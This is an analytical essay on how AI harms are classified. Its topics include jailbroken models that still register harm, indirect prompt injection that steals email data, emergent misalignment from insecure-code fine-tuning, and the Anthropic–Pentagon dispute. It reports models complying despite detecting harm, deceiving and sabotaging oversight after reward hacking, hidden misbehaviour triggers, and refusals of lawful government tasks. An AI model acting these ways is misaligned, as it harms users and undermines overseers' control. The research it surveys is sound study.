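Such a score might just reflect alarming vocabulary, so Zhao and colleagues also tested whether what it measured influenced the model's judgement. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests the model normally replied "No", but it replied "Certainly" when they pushed its internal state in the harmfulness direction. When they pushed it in the refusal direction instead, the reply generally stayed "No". Pushing in the harmfulness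 direction had changed the model's assessment of the request, while pushing in the refusal direction had mainly made it more likely to use words of refusal.

They then used the sign of the score as a detector and applied it to jailbreaks that had worked. The results amount to an estimate of how often a jailbroken model still registered the request as harmful:

| Share of successful jailbreaks that still scored as harmful | Persuasive rewording | Prompt templates | Machine-generated suffixes |
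|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 65.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2 | 75.0% | 53.5% | 100% |

In most of these groups, the model complied even though it still registered the harm. Persuasion looks more like deception because it often changed the score as well, and on Llama 2 it did so in most cases. The detector correctly classified between 78.5 and 100 percent of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply labeling everything harmful.

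These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and a position in a model's activation space is a belief only in a weak sense. Zhao and colleagues chose zero as the dividing line for convenience and say that the true boundary may lie elsewhere. *HARC* (2026) also reports separate signals for harm and refusal in five model families, and hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

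Shah and colleagues accept probes such as the harmfulness score as evidence of what a model knows. By their test, a jailbreak is both misuse and misalignment if the score stays positive, but only misuse if a false story turns the score negative.

### Norms that a model cannot weigh

In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, the philosopher Millière (2025) tries to explain why a model would recognize a harm and still go along with it. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A normative conflict arises when such norms together require two actions that the model can't both perform, for instance when helping the user would hurt someone else. According to Millière, the jailbreaks that are most effective and hardest to fix exploit these conflicts. They describe a situation in which helping seems urgent or the potential harm seems irrelevant, and the model acts on whichever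 disposition the wording activates most strongly.

People face such conflicts all the time. Millière borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone can keep a promise or prevent a serious accident but can't do both. Each duty has some weight on its own, and the person decides by comparing them in the circumstances. People can fail to do this well, as when a caller who claims to be a colleague locked out before a deadline gets an employee to ignore the security rules, especially if the employee is tired or rushed. But an employee with time to think can ask what would happen if the caller were lying and whether there is a safer way to help. Millière holds that models trained by current methods have no reliable equivalent of this deliberation.

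He calls their alignment shallow for two reasons. Training on human preferences makes unwanted abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them. The training also targets particular patterns of request and response, so a model that has learned to refuse one dangerous request will refuse similar ones but may not recognize the same conflict in an unfamiliar setting. Developers train against each new jailbreak as it appears, and attackers then find another.

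Millière replies to the objection that the models are merely gullible, perhaps because they understand too little about the world. He argues that many successful jailbreaks use plausible stories, and that the conflict would remain even if the stories were true. Even when a story is absurd, a model can usually tell that it is implausible if asked directly, so it has the necessary knowledge, but that knowledge does not determine how it responds to the jailbreak.

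His best evidence comes from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In his tests, R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. At other times it gave the forbidden information in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. He also cites results for OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model. On one standard test, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than the older GPT-4o, but 28 percent of attacks still succeeded. On a public platform where people compete to jailbreak models, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

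R1 and o1 are old models, and their failure rates may not hold for models from late 2026. The pattern in R1's reasoning is more informative than the rates. It agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found by a different method, which is that the model detects the harm but this has too little influence on its output. This account fits suffixes of meaningless characters less well, because they suppress refusals without presenting a moral conflict. Millière leaves these suffixes aside, saying that a dedicated classifier can easily detect them.

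He proposes training models to detect conflicts between norms and reason about them. He considers OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" a promising start. It teaches a model to consult written safety policies as it reasons, and when OpenAI applied it to o1, the model blocked more harmful content and refused fewer legitimate requests. He opposes deleting dangerous knowledge from models, partly because a model often needs that knowledge to recognize a dangerous request.

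Millière defines alignment by a model's behaviour, to avoid saying whether a model can have moral values. Every successful jailbreak is an alignment failure on that definition, so the dispute can't be settled by his use of the term. He also describes the resulting harm as misuse. But he gives a reason to think that the weakness comes from training, which would make it intrinsic by the DeepMind test.

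### Why jailbreak rates are a poor measure of alignment

Even if jailbreaks can reveal misalignment, the history of robustness research suggests caution in ranking models by how often attackers succeed. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that poorly chosen objectives held the field back for a decade. Researchers concentrated on improving benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous evaluation. Later studies broke more than 50 defences from leading conferences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences were published.

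That happened even though the problem was relatively well defined. Most of the early work concerned programs that classify images. For an input x and a program f, researchers wanted to know the worst-case change R(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), where x′ is any altered version of x that the rules allow and d measures the difference between two outputs. For images, the rules could limit how much each pixel changed, and d only had to record whether the label changed. A successful attack gives a lower bound on R(x), and a mathematical proof can sometimes give an upper bound.

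Both parts of the definition become vague for a language model, because an attacker can write any text and there is no agreed measure of the distance between a harmless answer and a harmful one. People disagree about what is harmful, and some answers are neither refusals nor real help. Researchers therefore often use another language model as a judge. Schwinn and colleagues cite findings that these judges are often only slightly better than guessing, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also finds that they don't measure robustness reliably. Automated attacks are weaker than skilled human attackers, so a model that survives them may look safer than it is.

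Schwinn and colleagues say that this research does not separate alignment from robustness. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure under attack, but some models will reproduce such text for anyone who asks because their developers never trained them not to. Their low scores reflect that design choice rather than the effect of the attack. With commercial models, outsiders also can't tell whether new resistance to an attack comes from the model or from a filter the company has placed around it. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 therefore does not show how firm the model's own refusals are.

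One recommendation is to break the problem into parts that researchers can measure. For example, they could test whether a model resists attacks meant to elicit a single, easily detected behaviour, such as using slurs, which a simple program can check for. They could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. They would then know in advance that a successful attack exists, and could compare methods of finding it without judging whether any text was harmful. Another recommendation is to do more work on open models, which don't change without notice.

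The simpler tests are less realistic, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. People have jailbroken leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed, and a laboratory exercise about slurs would probably not have uncovered them. Real attackers also face whole systems with filters and account monitoring. But the simpler tests have an advantage in the dispute about misalignment, because they separate how a model behaves under pressure from what its developer wanted.

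*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) adopts part of this separation. Testers give a system a plain hazardous request, then an adversarially altered version of it, and measure how much the system's safety behaviour deteriorates. A system that complies with the plain request has a safety problem whether or not anyone attacks it. But the benchmark tests whole systems, so a good result may come from a classifier outside the model. Researchers also need something like the probes that Zhao and colleagues built to tell whether a model whose score dropped was deceived or recognized the harm.

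### Instructions from a stranger

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the user is usually the victim. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* distinguishes indirect from direct prompt injection. In the direct kind, the user tries to get around restrictions set by the company that built an application on the model. Millière, however, applies "prompt injection" to jailbreaks in general.

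Narayanan and colleagues worry little about most jailbreaks, but they take this one seriously. They compare chatbot jailbreaks to failures of content moderation on social media, where a single lapse usually does little damage. A model with access to someone's email is more like ordinary software with a security hole. An attacker can send an email containing instructions, and the model may follow them and hand over the user's personal data. They call it "extremely dubious" to rely mainly on the model's alignment in such products. Few models had this kind of access when they wrote, but agents now routinely read outside material and act on it, so the security comparison fits many more products.

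In such a theft, the user asked for something innocent, perhaps a summary of the morning's mail, and the attacker may never have opened an account. The DeepMind definition of misuse mentions only the user, so read literally it excludes the theft. The theft isn't a structural risk either, because one person is clearly at fault. That leaves misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the model knew, and neither category takes the attacker's role into account.

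The test for knowledge gives an uncertain answer, because the harm depended on the instructions coming from a stranger and the model may not have been able to tell that they did. If the model's input marked the email as outside material, the model could in principle have used that fact, and the reason for the harm is intrinsic. If the product combined the user's request and the email without marking which was which, the model may have had no way to tell them apart, and the reason is extrinsic. Two thefts that look identical to the victim could therefore fall into different categories because of how an engineer formatted the input.

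Prompt injection still fits the spirit of misuse, since Shah and colleagues sort harms by which party has bad intent. The definition of misuse could include it if "user" became "any person whose input reaches the system". Developers would still need different countermeasures, because vetting customers and suspending accounts don't stop an attacker who only needs to send an email.

Prompt injection also weakens the defence that Pope and Belrose offered for jailbreaks. A human still controls the model, but neither the developer nor the user chose that person. It no longer matters that the phrase "designers/users" groups the two together, since both want the model to ignore the attacker. In that respect, a successful injection is a clearer failure of the system than a jailbreak, where the model at least does what its user wants.

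A jailbreak used for harm is misuse under the definitions, and it is also misalignment if the model detected the harm but complied anyway. Alignment research of the kind Millière proposes would be the most direct way to prevent such cases, with classifiers as a second barrier. When a user deceives the model about the facts or gets past only an outside classifier, better misuse safeguards are more promising, because a model with exactly the intended aims could produce the same output. An indirect prompt injection counts as a mistake or as misalignment, depending on what the model could detect about the source of its instructions. Robustness work would do the most to prevent it, by making the system keep outside text separate from the user's instructions and by limiting what an agent can do after reading such text.

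## Fine-tuning on insecure code that made models broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak changes only its input. To fine-tune a finished model, someone trains it further on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the desired answers. This adjusts the model's weights, making similar answers more likely. Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own work, and OpenAI has sold fine-tuning as a service. Companies generally expect the effects to stay close to the subject of the examples.

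In February 2025, researchers released results that contradicted this expectation. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version that *Nature* later published, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with a program without mentioning security, and the answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time on new tasks.

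The model also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost none of the effect.

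These percentages depend on how the researchers scored the answers. A copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment. In *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that most models gave misaligned answers about 3 percent of the time or less on a second set of questions, which was fixed in advance. The researchers replied that they wanted to show that the effect exists, and that a model that urges users to commit suicide is dangerous even if it rarely does so.

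In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and separately measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways.

### What the controls ruled out

Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none of them became misaligned in a similar way.

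The first kind learned from secure code. It stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on programming tasks was not enough to cause the effect.

For the second kind of control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching. The flawed programs were identical, yet the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Flawed code harms a user who asked for working code but helps a teacher who wants an example. The referee suggested a simpler explanation, in which the teaching requests supply a strong harmless context that prevents the training from spreading, without the model perceiving any deception. The result is consistent with both explanations, but it shows that the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment.

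The third kind was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which permanently produces the effect that a jailbreak has for one conversation. In the training data described in yongzx's blog post *“Emergent misalignment” vs “Jailbroken models”*, 98 percent of the examples were harmless, and in the other 2 percent the assistant complied with a harmful request, such as one for instructions on extracting poison from a plant.

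### Complying with harm and volunteering it

The model trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests, but it offered unsolicited harmful views and advice when users asked innocent questions. The model trained to comply accepted harmful requests more often but did not show the same broad misalignment on innocent questions. The insecure-code model also did worse than the comparison models on two larger tests, one of whether a model repeats common human falsehoods and one of whether it violates ethical norms in social situations.

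| Model | Reply to an openly harmful request | Reply to an innocent question |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Usually refuses | No misaligned answers |
| Trained to accept harmful requests | Often complies | No comparable broad misalignment |
| Trained on insecure code | Usually refuses | Misaligned 20% of the time |

Each model did worse than the other on one of the two tests, which can't be explained by a single quantity of "safety" that safety training gives a model and any bad fine-tuning reduces. If there were such a quantity, the model that had lost more of it would have done worse on both tests. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning when one patient has lost speech but not comprehension and another the reverse.

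The experiment is better evidence of misalignment than any collection of jailbreaks because the models gave harmful answers to innocent questions. When a model answers a harmful request, it could be obeying the user or acting on some harmful tendency of its own, which is why people still argue about what ordinary jailbreaks show. Obedience can't explain a harmful answer to an innocent question. The researchers also started from the same model each time and changed only the training, so differences between the original models can't explain the result either.

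The comparison was unequal, because every example in the insecure-code set was bad but only 2 percent of the examples in the other set were. Even so, more training in compliance would probably not have produced broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained for internal research to answer every query and never refuse. It scored 7 percent on the paper's measure of misalignment, but the bad answers came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It became broadly misaligned only after further fine-tuning on bad advice. The 7 percent is still troubling, because the suggestions of suicide were unprompted and probably a side effect of the helpful-only training. Compliance and unprompted harm are therefore separable, but training a model to comply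 can also produce some unprompted harm.

The *Nature* referee was not convinced that the distinction was new. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, so the referee thought it unsurprising that a narrow dataset could undo alignment more widely. Betley and colleagues answered that refusal protects against misuse, whereas their model produced harmful content when nobody was trying to misuse it. The table supports them because it shows that their model still refused harmful requests, which it would not have done if it had simply lost its refusals.

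It is harder to say that the insecure-code model has bad aims. Betley and colleagues claim only that its behaviour is misaligned, because the harmful answers don't seem to serve any goal. In one test, whether the model was told it would gain or lose points made no important difference. The experiment separates willingness to help with harm from a tendency to produce harm without being asked. Such a tendency is weaker than a plan, but it would matter just as much to a user who acted on the advice.

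### The persona account and its critics

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthened something like a bad character that the model already contained. Wang and colleagues looked for this character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable themes. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether that removed it.

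Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. Several others responded to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. In reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for wrong answers, the written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

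Their explanation begins with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue many kinds of text, including the speech of villains. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give someone flawed code. Fine-tuning can therefore easily make flawed code more likely by strengthening the villain character, but this also makes the other things a villain might say more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open models. By strengthening single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models. They also searched a million web documents for the source of those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

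The fine-tuning also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Training on bad advice reduced this feature's activity more than any other's. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the affected models.

The toxic persona feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Some jailbreaks therefore probably use, temporarily, the same mechanism that bad fine-tuning strengthens permanently. This makes it harder to separate complying with harmful requests from causing harm unprompted, although it doesn't change how the two models behaved.

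Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona. They measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activity. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The same content also produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average when written as code than when written as advice, whichever format it was originally in.

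They also tested whether different datasets strengthen the same direction associated with misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. The rate fell to 1.30 percent when they removed the direction found in that model, but rose to 15.28 percent when they instead removed the direction found in a model trained on insecure code.

These results are strong evidence against one universal evil persona but are compatible with several partly overlapping personas. Wang and colleagues had already found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of features and behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) likewise describes a partially shared set of directions. Domingues and colleagues still considered the cause unresolved in November 2026, because nobody has properly tested the explanations against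 one another. Each rests on different models, data and training methods.

### How far the effect can be reversed

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on good examples. Secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers after 35 training steps, or little more than a hundred examples. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the insecure code, worked nearly as well and left a misalignment rate of 0.5 percent. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples therefore seem to suppress the broad misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

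Later work casts doubt on whether the reversal is so easy. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples reversed misalignment almost at once, but traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers. After any of the three, a model could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues.

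One of those remedies is inoculation prompting, in which the training examples include an instruction to behave badly so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved well by default. Telling them "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and telling them that they write insecure code also did so to some degree. A company that fine-tuned a model for programming might well include a sentence like the one about insecure code by accident.

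Preventing the effect may be easier than reversing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping training early could avoid the problem. For GPT-4o, much gentler training removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task. Betley and colleagues were more pessimistic about early stopping because, in their experiments with an open model, learning the task and becoming misaligned did not separate cleanly enough.

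### One model, several labels

Suppose three parties fine-tune the same model on the same 6,000 examples with the same settings and end up with identical weights. One is a customer who wants to harm people, one is a customer who didn't check the data, and one is the developer, who didn't check it either. Each puts the model into a chatbot. A teenager tells the chatbot they are bored, and it suggests something dangerous.

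The hostile customer's case is realistic because the examples look like ordinary buggy code. Betley and colleagues say that OpenAI's classifiers for fine-tuning data did not recognize their datasets as malicious. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a message contained a particular trigger, which would help an attacker get past tests. Under the DeepMind definitions, the customer's case is misuse, since modifying a system to cause harm counts as using it. It is also misalignment, because the harmful answer comes from the model's training and the developer wouldn't endorse it. But in their reply to the referee, Betley and colleagues say that misalignment covers dangerous behaviour "without involvement of malicious users", which would make the case misuse alone.

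A careless customer could get the same result by accident. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users. Training on data from another AI system is also a risk. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate number sequences, removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666, and found that training on the rest could still pass on the misalignment. But a few bad examples may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. Betley and colleagues accept that customers who check their data carefully are unlikely to have this problem.

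The careless customer's case is misalignment under both sets of definitions, regardless of the customer's negligence. The customer made a mistake in the everyday sense, but DeepMind's definition of a mistake requires an extrinsic reason, and here the reason is in the training.

A developer can cause something similar through reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat to get high scores in training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and sabotage. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight after similar training, but no broad misalignment on their main test. Such cases are misalignment under either definition. But if a developer trained the model in order to hurt people, the harm would match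 the developer's intent, and none of the four DeepMind areas would cover it.

| Who trained the model, and why | DeepMind definitions | Betley and colleagues' distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, to cause harm | Misuse and misalignment | Misuse |
| Customer, through carelessness | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Developer, through carelessness | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Developer, to cause harm | None | Misalignment, read literally |

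An engineer examining the weights would find no difference between the rows. Fine-tuning also makes it unclear who the developer is, because one company trained the original model and another fine-tuned it. If the hostile customer counts as the developer of the modified model, then the developer intended the harm, and the case moves from the first row to the last.

Under the DeepMind definitions, the insecure-code model's harmful answers are misalignment, because training caused them and OpenAI would not have endorsed them. Even a narrower reading of "knowing" has some support, since *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites work in which such models' self-ratings tracked how misaligned they were. The training was not misuse, because the researchers meant no harm. Alignment research would have done the most to prevent the result, by showing how the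 effects of narrow training spread and by testing fine-tuned models on unrelated questions. Refusal training and account checks would not have prevented it, because the people asking the questions were innocent. If the customer were hostile, the developer would also need misuse safeguards that screen the training data. One of the more promising tools for such screening comes from alignment research. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers.

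## Military use of Claude and harm under authorized orders

When a developer builds a model to hurt people, the harm falls outside DeepMind's four areas. This is plausible because armed forces injure people on purpose and with legal authority, and they buy AI systems to help them. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over whether the company could limit how the military uses its model.

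US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

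In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing laws. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch if it preferred another supplier.

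On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo against it, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

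### Two rulings on the same conduct

The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The narrower law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The broader one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

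On August 27 the California court set aside the designation under the narrower law. Judge Rita Lin held that the law targets covert acts such as hacking and does not cover openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that its case against Anthropic was ultimately about trust. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it.

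The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation under the broader law on September 25, by two votes to one. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public views. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the verbs around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts, and that Congress did not mean to include a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

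The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law. The two laws differ on whether bad intent matters, as do the schemes for classifying AI harms. If intent matters, Anthropic is a difficult supplier but not a saboteur. If only the effect matters, almost any supplier could qualify as one. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, in The National Law Review, gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

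Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work.

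### When an authorized order is misuse

Suppose an officer, on orders from superiors and without breaking any law, uses Claude to compile files on millions of Americans. While Anthropic's ban is in force, this is misuse, because the developer objects. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", the same act would not count as misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because the model would be doing what its developer had agreed to.

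| Use of the model | Customer | Developer | Law | DeepMind area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance with Anthropic's ban in force | Sanctions it | Forbids it | Allows it | Misuse |
| The same surveillance after the developer accepts "all lawful uses" | Sanctions it | Sanctions it | Allows it | None |
| An employee secretly runs such a search to harass someone | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Misuse |
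| An attack on enemy troops, with a human choosing the target | Sanctions it | Sanctions it | Allows it | None |

Changing the supplier has the same effect as changing the contract. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one of them supplied the model, the officer's files would move from the first row to the second, although the people in them would lose just as much privacy.

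The definition also requires the user to intend harm, which is awkward to apply to a government. An official who orders surveillance may sincerely believe that it protects people. An officer who orders an attack on enemy troops intends to injure them, but the laws of war may permit it. If lawful injury doesn't count as harm, an officer could break Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons without misusing the model. If it does count, much ordinary military work done with the developer's consent causes harm that falls into none of the areas. The same question about lawful force arises under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of malicious use, which doesn't depend on the developer's consent.

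Anthropic could not have enforced its bans by technical means. The California court describes them as purely contractual. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. The classifiers and account checks that protected Claude Fable 5 depend on the developer running the service, whereas the Pentagon runs Claude on systems that Anthropic can't access. An officer could therefore misuse Claude without Anthropic finding out.

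### Maven and the school in Minab

On February 28, the day after the break with Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US strikes that day hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Fox News reported that the US military has confirmed it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says humans make the final decisions.

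Most public information about the cause comes from Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. It also reported that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the school as a target, and that some military staff had trusted Maven too much. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

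Claude's part in the strike is even less certain. Press reports say Maven was running Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. That is plausible, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

In a later experiment, the evaluation company Vals gave several AI models public satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets, sometimes no more than three. The photographs showed a wall between the school and the military compound next to it. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real, and in 72 percent when told they came from a video game. No other model marked the school as often, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. The experiment is not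 evidence about the strike itself, though it is easy to mistake for it.

The experiment shows that a leading model can make this error from pictures that contain the relevant evidence, which supports what Amodei had told the Pentagon about reliability. It doesn't show that Claude helped to choose the school in February. Anthropic's safeguards also did badly in the wider set of tests. No classifier blocked a request, models rarely refused, and those that did often complied once the researchers described the battle as a game. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was developing more safeguards.

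If the reports are right, the strike was not misuse, because the staff wanted to hit a military target. The area it belongs to depends on what imagery Maven had. If the imagery was too old to show that the building had become a school, the reason for the error was extrinsic and the recommendation was a mistake. If Maven had recent pictures like those in the Vals test, its input contained the relevant evidence and the reason was arguably intrinsic. The error would then be misalignment under the scheme's definition, though most people would call it poor image recognition. The scheme has no area for the staff's over-reliance on the software. Structural risk doesn't fit well either, because a single analyst who checked a current photograph might have prevented the strike.

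### The view from the customer's side

A commander sees a model that declines a lawful task as defective. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). In 2025, Claude also refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

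Michael's memo focused on the company, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its bans if the Pentagon phoned to ask. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to the operation and had never asked to approve military decisions. It had offered a contract clause disclaiming any right to "control or veto" them, according to a sworn statement quoted in *anthropic vs dow 6 the court rules*.

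Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty an army can't accept. This is reasonable up to a point, just as an ambulance's manufacturer shouldn't decide which patients it collects.

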